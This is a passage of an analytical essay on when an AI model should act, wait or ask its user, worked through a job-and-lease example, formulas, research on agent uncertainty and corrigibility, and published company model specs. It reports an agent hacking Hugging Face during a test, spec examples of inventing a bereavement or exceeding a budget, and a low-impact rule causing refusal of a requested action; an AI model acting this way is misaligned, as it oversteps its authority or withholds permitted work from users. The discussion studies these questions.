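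Such an experiment is feasible for small matters. Volunteers could agree to let an assistant delay a random selection of their bookings, purchases and emails by a day, a week or a month. They would report what they lost from each delay and, six months later, which instructions they regretted. The share of delayed instructions they withdrew before the assistant acted would show how often waiting catches a mistake.

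If 5% of instructions are mistakes, researchers would need about 1,800 instructions to estimate that share to within one percentage point. They could collect that many restaurant bookings quite quickly, but people rarely move to another city, and few would let a researcher randomly choose when to send their letter of acceptance.

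## Where the threshold for commitment should sit

An assistant should be much surer before it sends a notice on a lease than before it books a restaurant, because a wrong notice can lose someone her home, while a wrong booking is a nuisance. The earlier threshold, p* = 1 − c/(qL), shows how much surer. The table keeps c = 5 and q = 0.25 and changes only L, the loss from a mistake. It also covers asking, assuming as before that a question bothers her by four points and that her answer settles the matter. Asking then beats acting whenever (1 − p)L is more than four, so the assistant should act without asking only if p is above 1 − 4/L.

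| Loss from a mistake (L) | Confidence needed to act rather than wait | Confidence needed to act rather than ask | Expected outcome of acting at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 98.5 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 90 |
| 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.998 | 0 |

Waiting for decisive evidence is worth 80 points in every row, and asking is worth 96.

L might be 30 if the landlord lets her withdraw her notice for a small fee, which puts the threshold at 0.33. With only two possible aims, one always has a probability of at least 0.5, and acting on it is worth at least 85 points. The assistant should therefore never wait, and if it cannot ask, it should act on the likelier aim. The same is true whenever L is below 40, twice the average loss from waiting. L might be 2,000 if she would be giving up a protected tenancy she could never get back. Acting at 95% confidence is then worth 80 points less than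 waiting.

A rule that requires 95% confidence for everything therefore makes the assistant wait in some cases where it should act, and act in others where it should wait. If the assistant is 60% sure and a mistake loses 30 points, acting is worth 88 points and waiting is worth 80, but the rule makes it wait. If it is 96% sure and a mistake loses 2,000, acting is worth 20 and waiting is worth 80, but the rule makes it act. The other two numbers also vary between actions. For example, an invitation for tonight loses all its value by tomorrow, and the assistant may get no further evidence before then.

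The bottom row also requires more precision than assistants have. Researchers would need about 1,500 comparable decisions to measure, within half a percentage point, how often an assistant is right when it is 99% sure. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only at later stages, when an assistant often reaches the step it cannot undo.

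An assistant also cannot work out its confidence in a whole task by multiplying its confidence in the separate steps. If it is 95% sure of each of ten steps, its chance of getting them all right is 60% if the errors are independent, but 95% if they would all come from the same misreading of her instruction. Lin and colleagues found that errors within a task are linked, so good estimates for single steps do not give a good estimate for the whole task. The assistant should therefore get her confirmation when the loss is as large as 2,000, whatever its own estimate of p, unless she has told it not to.

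### Sending one letter and holding the other

The assistant can answer the employer before it gives notice on the flat, as noted earlier, and each letter then has its own threshold. Suppose the delay in answering the employer loses four of the five points a week, and the extra rent loses one. Suppose also that wrongly accepting the job loses 40 points, since she could withdraw with an apology, while wrongly ending the lease loses 160. The totals are still c = 5 and L = 200, but the thresholds differ:

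job: 1 − 4/(0.25 × 40) = 0.60

lease: 1 − 1/(0.25 × 160) = 0.975.

At 95% confidence, the assistant should accept the job today and hold the notice. The expected outcome is 100 − 0.05 × 40 − 1/0.25 = 94 points, compared with 90 for sending both letters and 80 for holding both. Asking her to confirm the notice also scores 94, after subtracting four points for the inconvenience, and takes a day instead of a month. With a single threshold of 0.90 for the whole task, the assistant would have sent the notice too early.

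Some steps hardly need a threshold. The assistant can look up the notice period, draft both letters and collect quotes from removal firms, because she loses almost nothing if she decides to stay. It should do these first and leave giving notice until last.

It should ask about the notice at the start, though, because a late answer can lose its value. It can then continue with everything that doesn't depend on her reply, and stop only if it reaches the notice before she has answered.

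When an assistant splits a decision into steps, the steps can be easy to undo individually but hard to undo together. A user can withdraw her acceptance of a job, and she can tell her present manager that she has changed her mind about leaving. But if the assistant has accepted the job, told the manager, sold the sofa and booked the van, reversing all four is much harder than reversing any one of them. Before each step, the assistant should estimate what it would take to reverse everything done so far.

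### How long to wait, and what reopens the decision

With a constant q, waiting is either worthwhile every week or never, so the formula sets no time limit. A real assistant does not know q, and each silent week is a sign that there may be nothing to wait for. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give a formula for an agent searching records that may not contain the answer, and it fits waiting equally well. Let r be the probability that decisive evidence is on its way at all, and suppose that if it is, it has a one-in-four chance of arriving each week. After k weeks of silence, the chance that it arrives in the next week is

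q(k) = 0.25r(0.75)^k / (1 − r + r(0.75)^k).

Suppose the assistant is only 80% sure that she wants to move, L is 200 and r is 0.8. Waiting another week gains 40q(k) points on average and loses five, so it is worthwhile while the chance q(k) is above 0.125. That chance starts at 0.20 and falls to 0.12 after five silent weeks, so the assistant should stop waiting then.

A five-week limit on waiting is worth about 67 points, compared with 60 for acting at once. A 20-week limit is worth 56, less than acting at once. With no limit, the assistant has a one-in-five chance of waiting forever. A ten-week limit is still worth 65, so setting the limit a few weeks off does little harm, and a rough limit is much better than none.

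The employer may set an earlier date. The assistant should tell her at the start when it will stop waiting and what it will do then, so that she can object. What it does then need not be the action she first asked for. Suppose a mistake would lose 2,000 points, and the assistant is 95% sure and has received no evidence. The action she asked for then has an expected value of zero, while commuting from her present flat is worth 40 points, so the assistant should end the wait by choosing the commute.

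Once the assistant has decided, it needs a short list of events that would make it reconsider. The list lets it respond to real news without wasting effort and pestering her by reconsidering after every message. The passage of time alone should not be on the list. For the Leeds job, the list might include a change in the salary or start date, a new offer from the landlord, a purchase that makes sense only if she stays, and any request from her to stop.

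Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports a similar arrangement in OpenAI's current Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. A model that a user has authorised to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking must still stop if the supplier's bank details change from one month to the next, because fraudsters posing as suppliers often begin that way.

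The list should be longer before an irreversible step than after it. At p = 0.95 and L = 200, evidence just over twice as likely if she wants to stay as if she doesn't brings the assistant's confidence below 0.90, so it should hold the letters. Renewing her gym membership, which is four times as likely if she wants to stay, would be enough. Suppose instead that the assistant has already sent the letters, today is the last day to withdraw them, and withdrawing loses 20 points. Withdrawing them without asking her is worthwhile only if the assistant's confidence falls below 0.45, which takes evidence about 23 times as likely if she wants to stay, though weaker evidence may still justify asking her.

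### When many agents share one person

A question that bothers her by four points may be a minor burden if she has one assistant, but if she runs twenty, each question also delays the other nineteen. In Wang and colleagues' model of this situation, each agent has one task, with some work it can do straight away and one missing fact, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept. In each period the agent can search old records for the fact, do the other work, wait, or ask the person all the agents share. She is available in each period with probability a, and answers at most one question at a time.

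The agents together try to keep four costs low: the delay to each task, the searches, the interruptions, and the time she spends answering. For the case where only she can supply the missing facts and no other work remains, Wang and colleagues derive a simple price. Two tasks that share her attention lose

min(w₁, w₂)/a

more in total than if each had a person of its own, where w₁ and w₂ are what each task loses per period of delay. She should answer the more urgent question first, and the other then waits an extra 1/a periods on average. If she is available half the time and the tasks lose four points and one point per period, the price is two.

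In the Leeds example, delay loses five points a week, or one per working day. Suppose she answers one question on about half of working days. Asking about the letters then loses two points to delay and four to the bother, but it is still worthwhile because it gains ten. If four other agents have equally urgent questions waiting, each adds two points and the total loss rises to 14, so at 95% confidence the assistant should send the letters without asking. If a mistake would lose 2,000 points, it should still ask, because the answer would be worth 100.

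This comparison includes acting on a guess, which the model leaves out. Its agents can only find the fact or ask for it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting agents act on a best guess and redo the work if it proves wrong. Until someone works that out, the model is better evidence on how agents should share her time than on when they should do without it.

One of its results is that no fixed ranking of questions by urgency or difficulty is always right. Suppose task A is urgent, but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If those are the only two tasks, she should answer A first. If there is also a third task whose answer only she knows, she should start with B, because the answer to A will probably be found in the records in the meantime, leaving her free for the third.

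The paper also shows that an agent with other work left to do can be right to ask sooner, because the answer may arrive while it is busy. In one example, adding a single unit of such work raises the chance from 0.50 to 0.75 that the person has to answer, even though the agent follows the best policy in both cases. Letting an agent withdraw a question it has since answered for itself can also lead to more questions and a better overall result. The number of questions an assistant asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses a person's time.

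Wang and colleagues built a policy that counts the delay each question imposes on other tasks when deciding whether to ask it. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its loss was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules, one of which was always to ask. Its advantage over a similar policy that ignored the other tasks was only 2.3% with four tasks, so coordinating questions brings little benefit to someone with a handful of assistants. With 48 tasks, the advantage grew to 12.1%, and the policy used about five fewer answers. In a trial with language-model agents choosing suppliers, the policy made no difference when the person was always available and searching was expensive. When she was available a quarter of the time, it reduced the loss by 11% on average, but the trial covered only ten sets of tasks and the reductions varied widely.

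In that trial, a script that always gave the right answer stood in for the person. In the model, her availability in one period also has no effect on her availability in the next. Real people tend to deal with several questions in one sitting, which would make each extra question less of a burden than the formula implies. An assistant that saves its less urgent questions for such a session could still ask at a confidence where it would otherwise have to guess.

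### Options over the task and options over the assistant

Sending the letters means she can no longer have both the flat and the job in Leeds, but it need not take away her ability to stop the assistant, correct it or give it something else to do. People who want an assistant to preserve options often fail to distinguish keeping choices open from keeping control of the assistant. Here, keeping both cities open loses five points every week, while keeping a working cancel button loses almost nothing until she presses it.

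Even a built-in delay loses little if it is short. Suppose the mail program holds every letter for an hour so that she can cancel it. Delay loses five points a week, so an hour loses 0.03 points. When the assistant sends the letters, doubt about her aim loses ten points on average, so the delay is worthwhile if she catches just one mistake in 300. Russell's off-switch argument supports this kind of option.

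Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) formalizes the idea. His agent has five separate rewards instead of one: for deferring to people, leaving their access to the off switch intact, telling the truth, limiting its effects on the world, and doing its task. He ranks them in that order and weights them so that no gain in a lower reward can make up for a loss in a higher one. For example, if the task can earn at most 100 points and the smallest failure to defer loses one, multiplying the reward for deference by anything above 100 is enough. The agent can then pursue its task decisively, because even a perfect result would not make up for blocking the switch.

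Nayebi proves that such an agent stays correctable in a version of the off-switch game where the person and the machine each see only part of the situation. He extends the result to many steps and to agents that learn the five rewards imperfectly, with an upper limit on the probability of a violation. He also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever break the rules, although checking over a fixed number of steps is possible.

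Ending a lease has a large effect on the world, so an assistant that ranks the fourth reward, for low impact, above its task might refuse to do it. The designer has to exclude effects the user has asked for when measuring impact, or the safety rules will cause the same endless hedging.

Deference can do harm too. The person holding the switch may be mistaken, as when Milli and colleagues' supervisor gives bad orders, or may be the wrong person, such as a father who has picked up his daughter's phone. Nayebi's weights rule out any trade-off, so his agent would obey a mistaken stop however much this harmed the task. This is usually acceptable in the Leeds example, where obeying a mistaken stop for a week loses five points and ignoring a correct one loses 200. Obeying is therefore better unless the stop has less than about a one in 40 chance of being correct.

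The calculation changes if the assistant is halfway through. If it has ended her lease but not yet signed for a flat in Leeds, stopping could leave her with nowhere to live, which is worse than either outcome she might want. The assistant can avoid this by signing for the new flat before giving notice on the old one. She can then stop it at any point and still have a home, though she would pay rent on both flats for a while. Where no safe order exists, the assistant should tell her before it starts that stopping midway would be the worst outcome.

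### What companies tell their assistants to do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all published rules on when an assistant should ask and when it should proceed. None of them sets a numerical threshold, and all treat doubt as one factor to weigh against others.

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models should use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025) told the assistant to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate, which is close to Raiffa and Schlaifer's rule. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* added that a model working on a loosely specified task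 should fill in details itself while carefully controlling its side effects.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old. The model should now check with the user when it expects that she might not endorse her request on reflection, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. But it must not treat its prediction of what she might decide as a decision she has already made, a rule Groll would support.

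In one of the new examples, which Clubic describes, a user has asked the model to keep him from ordering sweets on impulse, and then asks for a chocolate cake. The model asks one question and places the order if he confirms. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should not ask at all. OpenAI thus lets the later request override the earlier one after a single check, as Dworkin would for anyone thinking clearly. In another example, which Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports, the model may compare job offers using a preference for predictable hours that the user mentioned earlier, as long as it tells her about the assumption and lets her correct it.

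The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec makes control of side effects a user-level principle, so users can override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, because previously only OpenAI could alter the rule. It seems right that a user can accept the risk of an action that affects only her, but a lodger or employer whom the action also affects has not accepted that risk. By contrast, people's options over the assistant itself are now better protected. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a new section requires models to stay correctable and not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.

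Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have more than one reason that would be enough to settle the answer, so they teach little about hard cases. The cake and invoice examples support this. Neither shows what to do when the assistant is 95% sure and both a mistake and a delay would be serious, which is where a threshold would help. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so the document is evidence of how the company wants its models to behave, not of how they behave for users.

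Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models comes closest to the calculations here. It says that stopping for human input on a long task can waste a lot of time, and that Claude should look for ways to avoid this, such as asking a question while continuing to work or making its choices clear and reversible. It also says that Claude should be especially cautious before potentially destructive actions, and that the moment just before one is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. In the Leeds example, Claude should accept the job, draft the notice, and stop before sending it.

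Microsoft's *Scope services when in doubt*, one of the company's guidelines for designers of AI products, is the most cautious of the three. When a system is unsure of a user's goal, it should ask or do less. If a phone assistant does not know which of two Bills the user means, asking can be less trouble than calling the wrong one. The guideline also suggests learning preferences in advance and falling back on another strategy, as LookOut did when it opened the calendar at the right week. It gives little help with delay, because a user choosing between two names answers in seconds. It also tells designers to have the system compute its own uncertainty, which Lin and colleagues' results suggest is harder than it sounds.

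In February 2026, Anthropic also published figures on how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. About 35% of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and about 11% were to get approval before an action. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, but experienced users also let it run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with around 20% for new users.

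Experienced users stopped approving every step and relied more on being able to intervene. This fits the idea that the ability to intervene can replace many of the assistant's questions. The figures do not show whether those questions were worth asking, or whether users intervened early enough. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their work, so their habits may not suit someone whose assistant takes actions that are harder to undo, such as ending a lease.

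Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of actions by agents built on its models. Claude classed only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though it may have missed some. If the figure is roughly right, an assistant that asked for confirmation before every irreversible action would ask about eight times per thousand actions, which is probably few enough that people would still read the requests.

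Being highly confident about a user's aim does not permit an assistant to do more than she has authorised. Clubic reports another of the Spec's examples, in which a user tells the model to get a $150 change fee cancelled by any means, and it learns that the airline makes exceptions only for the bereaved. The model may not invent a death in the family. It must admit that it failed and ask whether she will pay. When the model books a business trip with an agreed $4,000 budget and 24-hour limit, it must keep to both even if exceeding them would serve the user better. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes a real case from 2026, in which an OpenAI agent hacked the company Hugging Face during a test.
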